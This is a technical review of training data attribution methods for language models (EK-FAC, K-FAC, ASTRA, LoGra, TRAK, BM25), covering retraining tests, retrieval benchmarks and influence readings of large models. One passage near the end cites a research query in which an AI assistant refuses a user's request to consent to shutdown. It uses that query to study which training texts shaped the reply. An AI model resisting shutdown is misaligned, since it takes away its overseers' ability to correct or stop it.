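K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues usually added the most approximation error. EK-FAC corrects them, but this recovered only 18 to 46 per cent of the lost LDS in these settings. Most of the loss came from steps that EK-FAC shares with K-FAC, so a step that adds little approximation error can still matter for attribution.

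The clearest mismatch came early in training, after 10 passes, when replacing $H$ with $G$ accounted for 4 per cent of the error but 72 per cent of the loss in LDS. The part of the Hessian that $G$ leaves out is large at that stage and shrinks as the network fits its data. This could matter for language models, which are often trained on each document only once. However, a single pass over a huge corpus may leave a model in a very different state from ten passes over 1,617 images.

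Links between layers mattered more in deeper networks. At 100 passes, removing them caused 9 per cent of the LDS loss at depth 1 and 26 per cent at depth 8, and the curvature between layers also grew strongly with depth. Large language models have dozens of layers, so EK-FAC might lose more in them. However, Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the curvature between blocks of weights shrinks, relative to the curvature within them, as the number of output classes grows. EK-FAC might therefore lose less in a language model, which has tens of thousands of classes, than in a digit classifier, which has ten, but the proof covers only untrained networks with at most one hidden layer.

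Hong and colleagues used no damping. They inverted only eigenvalues with absolute value above 0.0001, set the rest of the inverse to zero, and did not test other thresholds. All five methods therefore discarded the flattest directions, which damped EK-FAC would keep. The uncertainty was also considerable for deep networks and short training runs.

The experiments did not include Arnoldi. The result after 10 passes gives some support to Arnoldi's use of the full Hessian, but the Hessian in the experiments kept every direction above the threshold, whereas Arnoldi keeps only the steepest few.

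### Solving the same equation more accurately

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* compares EK-FAC with ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. Both methods used the same damping on the same models, so a difference in LDS shows how much EK-FAC's approximate inverse lowers the score.

The comparison covered seven tasks. Two were regression problems, three used MNIST or FashionMNIST images, and the other two were training the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning GPT-2 on 4,656 passages of Wikipedia text. The comparison used 1,000 retrained models for GPT-2 and 5,000 or 10,000 for each of the other tasks.

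ASTRA had the higher LDS on almost every task. It often reached about 0.5 with scores from one model, and averaging the scores of models trained with different seeds often raised this to 0.6. The gain differed by task:

- On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA, averaged over several models, scored 0.6. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, and ASTRA corrects the resulting errors.
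- On FashionMNIST, the more accurate solution helped much more after averaging over models. The paper suggests that randomness in training was the main obstacle there, so fixing the solver alone achieved less.

The extra computation per query was substantial for the small datasets. For MNIST, 200 iterations on batches of 256 images process 51,200 images, or more than eight passes over the 6,144 training images. For GPT-2, 300 iterations on batches of 16 process 4,800 passages, or about one pass. If a few hundred iterations are also enough for larger models, refining a handful of queries would take little computation compared with computing gradients for millions of documents.

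#### Keeping only the steep directions

The same paper comes closest to testing Arnoldi's main assumption by retraining. The researchers used EK-FAC to divide parameter space by curvature on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They computed influence using only directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, then with lower thresholds, down to 0.00001.

LDS was much lower with only the steep directions and rose as flatter ones were included. When an unaccelerated solver ran for longer, LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, because the flat ones were still improving. These results are evidence against the argument that flat directions contribute mostly noise.

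The curves do not measure Arnoldi itself, because the directions came from EK-FAC and the cut-offs were eigenvalues rather than a fixed number of directions such as 20 or 100. The damping was also lower, at 0.0001 compared with 0.0052 in the main experiments on these datasets, and lower damping makes flat directions more important. The curves cover one query per dataset, repeated over ten seeds.

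### EK-FAC against compressed gradients

Li and colleagues measured the LDS of EK-FAC and the compressed-gradient estimators on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model, trained from scratch on 232,585 passages of Wikipedia text. They trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data, then tested the estimators' predictions on 487 queries.

| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all 487 queries |
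|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, highest-scoring setting | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| LoRIF, compact setting | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| Dot product of projected gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.01 either way. EK-FAC's storage figure covers only its curvature statistics.

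LoGra and the dot product both used projected gradients of the same size, but LoGra also applied the inverse curvature correction, which raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312. This is the clearest evidence here that correcting for curvature greatly improves predictions of retraining, although random projection without it was often enough to find corrupted labels.

EK-FAC's lead over the compressed methods seems to come mostly from its uncompressed gradients. When Li and colleagues gave LoRIF larger projections and stored them without low-rank compression, its LDS rose to 0.388, too close to EK-FAC's to separate them, but it needed 2,298 GiB of storage. That version modelled the curvature along 16,384 directions per layer. With 4,096 per layer, the LDS was 0.353. These results do not apply directly to Arnoldi, because LoRIF gives the remaining directions equal weight instead of dropping them,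 and its damping depends on how many directions it models. They still suggest that a hundred directions for the whole network would capture little of the useful curvature.

EK-FAC's 20 hours are probably due as much to the software as to the method. LoGra took about 24 minutes to compute and store the compressed gradients of every training passage on the same kind of processor. Recomputing gradients for EK-FAC should take longer, since the queries may not all fit in memory at once, but it isn't obvious that it should take fifty times longer. Setup took another 7 hours for EK-FAC, 37 minutes for LoGra and 6 hours for the highest-scoring version of LoRIF.

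Li and colleagues also ran a leave-one-out test on a small task with 1,024 training examples. They removed 50 examples one at a time and repeated each removal with 50 seeds. The models with and without the example shared the same seeds, which cancelled some of the noise. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra.

For larger models, the tail-patch score replaced retraining. It is the rise in the probability of a query's output after the finished model is trained for one step on the training examples a method ranked highest for that query. On OLMo-3-7B, the average increase was 0.41 percentage points for the dot product, 0.55 for LoGra and 0.99 for the best version of LoRIF. On Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.18 for LoGra and 0.39 for LoRIF.

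Tail-patch and LDS agreed closely for the gradient-based methods on GPT-2 small, which supports using tail-patch as a substitute for LDS. But tail-patch takes one extra training step on a finished model, which is closer to the fine-tuning in the PBRF than to retraining without the examples. Li and colleagues did not run EK-FAC on the larger models or test Arnoldi at any size.

### Removing the evidence for a grammatical rule

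Researchers can also retrain a model without the examples that a method ranks highest. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using language models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. The task was to pick the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches".

The study used EK-FAC to rank every training sentence by its influence on some of these pairs, dividing each score by a measure of the sentence's gradient length so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate the ranking. It set aside sentences that directly contained the phenomenon, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus. Each retrained model started from the same weights as the original and trained on the data in the same order, and the researchers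 tested it on pairs they had not used for the ranking.

Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test pairs, as measured by BM25, also reduced accuracy less than removing the influential sentences.

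The effect was also specific to the phenomenon. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered scores by a median of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 points on another. EK-FAC therefore probably did not just select sentences that were useful for learning English in general.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find influential data in a language model trained from scratch. It does not show whether EK-FAC was needed, because the study did not remove sentences chosen by the gradient dot product or by Arnoldi. The study also tested 60,000 sentences as a group, which gives little evidence about whether EK-FAC ranked them correctly within the group or whether each score was the right size. The largest losses tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned. For one type of question, the original models chose the right sentence only 31 per cent of the time, which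 is worse than guessing.

Checking attributions against retrained models takes far more computation than producing them. Training the study's 275 models took about 5,700 hours on H100 processors. Fitting EK-FAC and scoring the sentences took 190 hours on slower processors.

### Deleting or rewriting fine-tuning examples

A similar experiment on fine-tuned models had a very different result. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. It tested four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and changed 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the same share as in the grammar study.

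The researchers took examples from both ends of the ranking. Giving more weight to the "helpful" examples or deleting the "harmful" ones should make the model decline more often. The effects of deleting examples or doubling their weight were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a steady trend either.

They then kept the selected questions but replaced the answers with statements declining to answer. This worked much better. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined.

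| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 49 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48 | 48 | 56 | 63 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42 | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| OLMo2-7B | 47 | 50 | 60 | 63 |

EK-FAC had therefore selected examples where a new answer made a large difference. On OLMo2-1B, rewriting the examples it chose had a larger lasting effect than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, the gradient dot product, gradient length or loss. Ranking by the absolute value of the influence score also worked well, so much of the benefit came from finding relevant questions, whatever the sign of their scores.

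The success of rewriting shows that EK-FAC is useful for choosing which data to edit. But its influence scores are predictions about the effect of reweighting the original examples, and those predictions largely failed when tested.

The grammar models were trained only on the corpus being edited, whereas the models in the rewriting study had already been pretrained. Pretraining may have taught them when to decline, so removing a few fine-tuning examples could have had little effect. The measurements also differed, since the rewriting study computed influence on the probability of particular refusals but counted how often the models declined. Neither study tested which of these differences was responsible.

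### Whether a better inverse answers the right question

An accurate inverse is useful only if the equation describes the effect the researcher cares about. Even an exact solution estimates the PBRF, not the result of retraining, so improving on EK-FAC could make estimates of the PBRF more precise without better predicting what retraining would do.

Bae and colleagues' measurements support this objection, because the error from the linear solver was the smallest of the five components they measured. The strongest evidence against it comes from ASTRA, where changing only the solver made predictions of retraining more accurate on almost every task, so the approximate inverse had been limiting accuracy.

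These findings are compatible because Bae and colleagues measured how far the outputs moved, whereas LDS depends only on the order of the subsets. An error that shifts every prediction by a similar amount can dominate their measurement without changing the LDS, but a small error that changes the order will lower it. Even so, ASTRA's scores of 0.5 to 0.6 leave much of the ranking unexplained, and a better inverse may not explain the rest.

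LDS usually compares a method's predictions with retraining results averaged over many seeds, while an influence score comes from one finished model. The average is more useful to a developer choosing data for the next training run. Someone investigating why a released model behaves as it does may instead want to know what would have happened in that same run, with the same seed, if an example had been missing. Averaging influence scores over several models brings them closer to the average effect across seeds and further from the effect in that particular run.

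### Differentiating through training

Another family of methods avoids the assumption that training has reached a minimum by following the training run itself. Suppose a model trains for $T$ steps by gradient descent on batches of $B$ examples, and give the example $z$ a weight of $1+\epsilon$ wherever it appears. Differentiating every update gives

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}\approx-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\frac{\eta_km_k}{B}\,(I-\eta_{T-1}G_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{k+1}G_{k+1})\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

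Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, $m_k$ is the number of times $z$ appears in batch $k$, and $G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix at that step. Each term is the change that $z$ made to the parameters at one step, after later updates have reduced it.

The reduction depends on the curvature. With a step size of 0.01, a thousand later steps shrink a parameter change along a direction of curvature 1 to 0.004 per cent of its original size, but leave 99 per cent of a change along a direction of curvature 0.001. The remaining effect of an example from early in training is therefore mainly in the low-curvature directions, which Arnoldi drops.

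SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes the formula practical to compute by dividing training into a few segments and treating the curvature and the gradient of $z$ as constant within each. For a segment of $K$ steps with step size $\eta$, the sum then has the same form as LiSSA's sum truncated after $K$ steps, so it acts like damping of about $\delta=1/(\eta K)$.

This is a reason to choose a particular damping value. In the ASTRA experiments on MNIST, each of three segments had 640 steps, and the effective step size, including momentum, was 0.3. The formula gives 0.0052, the damping value used for both EK-FAC and ASTRA.

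SOURCE needs checkpoints from the training run and a separate EK-FAC fit for each segment. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports that replacing part of SOURCE's EK-FAC calculation with ASTRA also improved its LDS in most settings. The same paper places MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) in this family of methods, which differ in how they approximate the derivative.

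These methods are arguably better suited than influence functions to the question about the original run, because they don't assume that training converged. The main argument against them is the amount of computation they require. Without simplifications like those in SOURCE, the calculation starts from one query's gradient and works backwards through every update, recomputing or loading the model's earlier states along the way. This gives the effect of every training example on that query, but each new query requires another pass through the whole run.

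EK-FAC also takes a lot of compute, but hundreds of queries can share one pass over the training data. Differentiating through training is therefore practical for a few important queries, or for models small enough to train repeatedly.

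## Retrieving the documents that taught a fact or a grammatical rule

Researchers can also test attribution methods with much less retraining by setting up the training data so that they know in advance which documents will teach the model a particular fact or rule. An attribution method then ranks the training data for a query, and the researchers count how many of those documents appear near the top.

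These retrieval tests use metrics from text search. Precision at 10 is the share of the ten highest-ranked documents that are correct. If $N$ documents taught a fact, recall at $N$ is the share of them that appear in the top $N$. Mean reciprocal rank is the average across queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct document, so a method whose first correct document is always fourth scores 0.25.

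*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced FTRACE-TREX, a test of how well a method traces facts to training documents. As *TRAK* (2023) describes it, researchers fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts, and each method must find the abstracts that express the same fact as a query. The baseline is BM25, a word-matching score that does not use the model. BM25 beat the gradient-based method TracIn on this test. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), which used a model with 8 billion parameters, BM25 also did better than TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact.

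### A document can state a fact without having taught it

BM25's success does not make it a good attribution method. If fifty documents state where Marie Curie was born, removing any one of them changes the model very little. The model may also have learned the fact in an earlier stage of training. And a document that never mentions Curie can make the right answer more likely, for example by teaching the model to answer questions about birthplaces with the name of a city.

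Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on the 1.56 million training examples of FTRACE-TREX and picked 50 facts that it learned in the process. The benchmark lists 11,522 examples that state these facts. For each of several selection methods, the researchers removed that many examples and fine-tuned the original model again. The table compares these models with ones fine-tuned on all the data.

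| Examples removed | Share of the listed examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the listed examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Ranked highest by BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Ranked highest by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| Ranked highest by TRAK | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Ranked highest by the gradient dot product | 8% | 7 points | 3 points |

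BM25 found far more of the listed examples than EK-FAC, but removing EK-FAC's selections lowered accuracy on the 50 chosen facts twice as much as removing BM25's. Removing EK-FAC's selections also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same types, such as other people's birthplaces, so EK-FAC had partly selected examples that teach the model how to answer a type of question. The drop on the 50 chosen facts was almost three times as large as the drop on these others.

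The same experiment compares EK-FAC with the gradient dot product by removing documents and retraining the model, a test that the earlier study of grammatical rules did not include. Both methods used the same model and loss, so the difference between 30 points and 7 comes from the curvature correction.

### Invented facts

To make the right answers less ambiguous, Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) from facts that could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, by training small matrices added to its layers. The attribution methods used only the gradients of the 130 million parameters in these matrices.

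In one task, the model learns 50 invented functions, each of which returns a constant. Another language model wrote the training documents, which include tutorials, cheat sheets and test files. The queries have the form "The output of f(67) is", which the researchers kept out of these documents. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase might go to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The queries use nouns and combinations of properties that the model has not seen.

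The table gives recall at $N$ on the function task as the number of documents per function rises.

| Method | $N=1$ | $N=5$ | $N=10$ | $N=30$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TRAK, 4,000 dimensions | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, 126,976 dimensions | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
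| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The task is easy for BM25 because each function has a unique name that appears in both its documents and the query. BM25 ranked the documents in a few seconds on an ordinary processor. The job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 candidate documents took 39 hours on an A100.

Yu and colleagues attribute the falling recall to redundancy, but the model also saw each document fewer times as the number of documents grew. They kept training at about 1,000 steps, so it saw each document 200 times when there was one per function and only 4 times when there were 50. Compression also explains much of TRAK's collapse, since the version with more dimensions kept about half of its recall. With ten documents per function, EK-FAC's recall also fell from 0.67 to 0.22 when the number of functions rose from 50 to 100.

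The researchers then added one distractor for every document. A distractor is a single line that copies the wording of a query and ends in the same answer, but is about a different function. Average recall fell to 0.06 for EK-FAC and to zero for TRAK, but was still 0.96 for BM25. Most of the distractors' high ranks were probably mistakes. A high rank would be correct if the distractor made the query's answer more likely, but adding the distractors lowered the models' accuracy in every setting.

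On the sorting task, EK-FAC did best among the gradient-based methods, but its average recall was only 0.19. BM25 scored 1.00 again, because each rule has its own vocabulary.

### Why cross-entropy mutes confident tokens

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. Let $\pi$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, $y$ the correct token and $p$ its probability. As in the derivation of the Fisher matrix, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's scores is $\pi-e_y$. Its entry for the correct token is $-(1-p)$, and its other entries add up to $1-p$. Taking out that common factor gives

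$$\pi-e_y=(1-p)\,(r-e_y),\qquad r_y=0,\quad r_c=\frac{\pi_c}{1-p}\ \text{ for } c\neq y.$$

The vector $r$ describes how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens. Its entries add to 1, so the length of $r-e_y$ lies between 1 and $\sqrt2$. Almost all the variation in the size of the gradient therefore comes from the factor $1-p$, which approaches 0 as the model becomes certain.

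The negative log-odds loss, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has exactly $r-e_y$ as its gradient with respect to the scores. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to the parameters have the same relationship:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

Under cross-entropy, a token with a probability of 0.99 keeps 1 per cent of its log-odds gradient, compared with 50 per cent for a token with a probability of 0.5. Once a model has learned a fact, it probably assigns a high probability to the token that states the answer, so that token contributes little to the document's score. For one document in the sorting task, cross-entropy scored the names of objects highest and ranked the document 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words naming the correct queue scored highest and the document rose to 12th.

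In principle, the inverse Hessian can undo this muting. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and only this training example constrains a certain direction in parameter space. In suitable units, the curvature along that direction is $p(1-p)$ and the gradient has size $1-p$, so the damped inverse turns the gradient into

$$\frac{1-p}{p(1-p)+\delta}.$$

Without damping, this equals $1/p$, which stays close to 1 even when the model is very confident. With $\delta=0.1$, it is 1.4 for a probability of 0.5 but only 0.09 for a probability of 0.99, so damping restores the muting. Yu and colleagues used almost no damping for EK-FAC on CATT, which may help explain its large lead over the gradient dot product. The cancellation can't be exact in a real network, where many tokens share each direction. Yu and colleagues also used EK-FAC to approximate the empirical Fisher matrix instead of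 $G$.

TRAK already computes log-odds gradients, but it then multiplies each document's score by a factor based on $1-p$. This roughly restores the cross-entropy weighting, so Yu and colleagues dropped the factor.

A score based on log-odds gradients no longer estimates the effect of giving a document more weight in the original training loss, so the argument for using it has to be empirical.

### Scoring only the strongest tokens

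A document's score is normally a sum or average over all its tokens, but most tokens have nothing to do with the query. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, where the answer token has a log-odds score of 20 and the others have random scores with an average of zero and a typical size of 1. The sum of the random scores typically varies by about 15, which makes the answer token's contribution hard to detect. The average of the ten highest scores is much more informative. It is about 4.0 for this document and 2.1 for one without the answer token, and it varies by chance by only about 0.2.

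This works only if the answer token scores highly to begin with. If the token had a probability of 0.99, cross-entropy would shrink its score from 20 to 0.2, and the token would probably not be among the top ten.

Yu and colleagues tested both changes, separately and together. The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
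|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, gradient dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors, gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, gradient dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

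On the function task, changing the loss used with the gradient dot product improved results more than switching from the dot product to EK-FAC. With the new loss, both methods were almost perfect, so the task no longer distinguished them. On the harder sorting task, EK-FAC still clearly outperformed the dot product, so the curvature correction remained useful with the better loss.

Changing the loss was not enough with distractors, because averaging over tokens favours short documents. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so averaging dilutes the real document's answer token far more. Summing the log-odds scores instead of averaging them raised recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the gradient dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. TrackStar stayed at 0.13 even with the top ten tokens. It scales every document's gradient to the same norm, which Yu and colleagues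 suspect also favours short documents.

The change of loss also helped on FTRACE-TREX. When the researchers removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and retrained, accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 44 points for EK-FAC (compared with 30 before the change), 40 for TRAK (compared with 8) and 22 for the gradient dot product (compared with 7). Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference. The best number of tokens to keep varies between tasks, and a researcher who doesn't already know the right answers has no obvious way to choose it.

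### Models trained with and without a property

*Under the Influence* applies the same idea to pretraining. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on a version without the sentences that contain the phenomenon. They kept only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. This is good evidence that the removed sentences had taught the full model the answer.

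Each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They compared K-FAC, TrackStar and the cosine similarity of gradients. All three methods used compressed gradients scaled to the same length.

For facts, the researchers similarly removed sentences that mention both parts, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with some that mention only one. The table shows the best influence method's precision at 10 for the largest models.

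| Property | Example | Best influence method | Precision at 10 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" | K-FAC | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions (wh-islands) | "Which girls ran?" | K-FAC | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | K-FAC | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
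| Facts, Common Corpus | Warsaw, capital, Poland | TrackStar | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw, capital, Poland | TrackStar | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC came close to TrackStar on facts, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexive pronouns, probably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for "himself". For facts, the same subtraction leaves a search for the answer's name, which finds many sentences that don't mention the other half of the fact. BM25 improved substantially on facts when the researchers ranked by the correct sentence alone.

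Many of the sentences that precision at 10 counts as errors were relevant. For reflexive pronouns, K-FAC also found sentences like "the boy hurt his knee", which show a pronoun agreeing with its subject. In the earlier retraining study, models lost accuracy without such indirect evidence, which suggests that these sentences can matter.

The results for facts are harder to interpret because the filtering barely worked. On Common Corpus, it lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the text only from 18.8 to 15.1 per cent, and there were just 52 facts that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong. In the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame the scaling of gradients to equal norm, which gives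 a single name more weight in a very short text.

#### The eigenvalue correction

The main experiments used K-FAC without the eigenvalue correction because the correction had added little in a smaller test. With 500,000 sentences per phenomenon and damping of 0.1, average precision was 56.1 per cent with the correction and 55.9 per cent without it. With damping of 0.01, it was 55.4 and 55.0 per cent. A faster version of K-FAC, which combines the curvature correction and the compression in one step, scored 54.1 and 52.7 per cent, so combining the steps reduced precision more than leaving out the eigenvalue correction did.

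Hong and colleagues found the correction more valuable when they compared influence scores with retrained models. The two results are compatible because precision at 10 counts any sentence with the right property as a success, so it doesn't measure whether a method orders those sentences correctly.

The test also compared query batching, which Grosse and colleagues used to share training gradients between queries, with compressing the training gradients. The two methods' rankings had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75. Query batching's precision was at most 6 points below the best version's, and the comparison used only 16 queries per phenomenon. Both methods involve compression, so the disagreement does not show which one is less accurate.

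### How damping changes the result

Bao and colleagues varied the damping in a fact-tracing test on BLOOMZ-560m, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They asked it questions such as "Where was X born?" and ranked encyclopedia sentences by their influence on the answer. They compared BM25, the gradient dot product, ordinary EK-FAC on the fine-tuned model, and their two-stage version, which uses the curvature of both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model.

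With damping of $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-8}$, the two-stage version beat every baseline, including BM25, on mean reciprocal rank and recall in the top ten. With damping of $10^{-4}$, it lost most of its advantage over the gradient dot product, as expected when the damping is large compared with most eigenvalues.

A damping value that is large for one model can be small for another. Bao and colleagues also used $10^{-4}$ in their solver comparison on a much smaller model, where EK-FAC gave very different scores from the gradient dot product. Grosse and colleagues set the damping as a fraction of the average eigenvalue, which at least adjusts for the overall scale of the curvature. Yu and colleagues followed the same principle on FTRACE-TREX and chose a fraction of one hundredth after testing several values on 200 separate facts.

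EK-FAC's win over BM25 is less certain than the effect of damping, and even the best method was far from perfect. To save computation, Bao and colleagues ranked only a few hundred candidates per question: the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer, and 100 other random sentences. This pool includes the wrong sentences that BM25 ranks highest, but not necessarily those that EK-FAC would rank highest. The model also had the right answer among its top three guesses for only 46 per cent of the benchmark's questions, so some queries may have been about facts it had not learned.

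Damping had a much smaller effect in *Under the Influence*, where a tenfold change moved average precision by about one point. Bao and colleagues varied damping by a factor of 10,000, and their results show more clearly that a comparison between EK-FAC and another method may depend on a single setting.

None of these retrieval experiments, including the two from 2026, tested Arnoldi. The muting of confident tokens is a reason to expect it to perform poorly. A direction that only confident tokens constrain has very little curvature, so it is unlikely to be among the few high-curvature directions that Arnoldi keeps. Log-odds gradients could not restore the directions Arnoldi had dropped. Yu and colleagues have released their documents, queries and fine-tuned models, so other researchers could test this prediction without training anything new.

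## What readings of large language models show

The retrieval tests depend on training data that researchers wrote or filtered for the purpose. This is rarely possible for a very large model, so researchers instead choose a query, score millions of training passages for their influence on it, and read the highest-scoring passages. Nobody knows the right answer in advance, so they judge the results by whether the passages look like a sensible source for what the model did.

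Grosse and colleagues were the first to trace language model behaviour to training data at scale, using influence functions on four models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries included facts, sums, code and conversations with an AI assistant. In one conversation, a user asks the assistant to consent to being shut down and it refuses. That reply came from a larger, fine-tuned model, while the influence scores are for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores therefore suggest which training texts made such a reply possible, but give little evidence of why the assistant gave it rather than another.

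### Which passages get a score

Grosse and colleagues sometimes scored only the passages that BM25 ranked as the best matches for a query. But for most of their findings, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, sharing computation across queries. They estimated that about 5 million random passages would usually contain as many highly influential ones as the BM25 selection.

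The selection method affects which passages rank highest. For the shutdown query on the largest model, the top passage in the unfiltered scan was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew say goodbye to its computer, Hal. Among the BM25 candidates, it was a monologue by the body parts of a chronically ill person. Grosse and colleagues warn that differences between two queries' filtered lists may come from the filter.

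An unfiltered scan still covers only a fraction of the corpus. For most queries, the highest scores roughly followed a power law. With the exponent fitted for the shutdown query, scanning ten times as many passages would typically raise the top score by a factor of 3 to 6, depending on which of two conventions the paper uses for the exponent. So the published lists are probably missing the most influential passages in the corpus.

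### How concentrated influence was

For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of total positive influence, depending on the query. This measure ignores negative scores, so it understates the concentration if many small scores are noise that would otherwise cancel.

A score of 1 means that adding one copy of a passage to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by 1, making the reply 2.7 times as likely. None of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model had a passage scoring above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. They conclude that the replies drew on many passages instead of copying a few. Scores also depend on the damping, so their absolute values are less reliable than their ranking.

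One test of whether the method could detect copying used six famous passages that the model could complete, including the Gettysburg Address. The top results always contained the exact text. Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to having a known answer, but it is easy, because an ordinary text search would have found the same passages.

### More abstract matches in larger models

The most striking pattern was a change with model size, which appears in some of the passages that Grosse and colleagues picked out for the smallest and largest models.

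| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rejects a trade between being helpful and being harmless | A comment on parody that shares the phrase "race to the bottom" | An article on designing objectives for AI agents |
| A word problem about selling clips | A legal text about clips on a lift | A worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| A joke reply naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band in the reply | A comic account of invented political disputes |

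Larger models also showed more influence between languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for two queries and translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, and their influence grew with model size.

Some of this evidence depends on what the researchers chose to show. They treated a passage as spurious if almost all its influence came from a handful of tokens, although they did not know whether such scores were errors or real effects. After they filtered out these passages, the friends calculation ranked second in influence, and other examples ranked third or fourth. Paid readers judged most of the top passages for seven queries to be relevant, but they saw no random passages for comparison. The researchers checked their estimates against the PBRF only in models of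 up to 810 million parameters, so the estimates may not be equally accurate for both columns of the table.

On average, influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model, but the training passages that ranked highest depended on which layers were counted. When Grosse and colleagues counted only the middle third, the top passages were related to the query by theme. With only the lower or upper third, the top passages tended to share words with the query. A method that looks only at the last layer, as much earlier work did, would miss the thematic matches.

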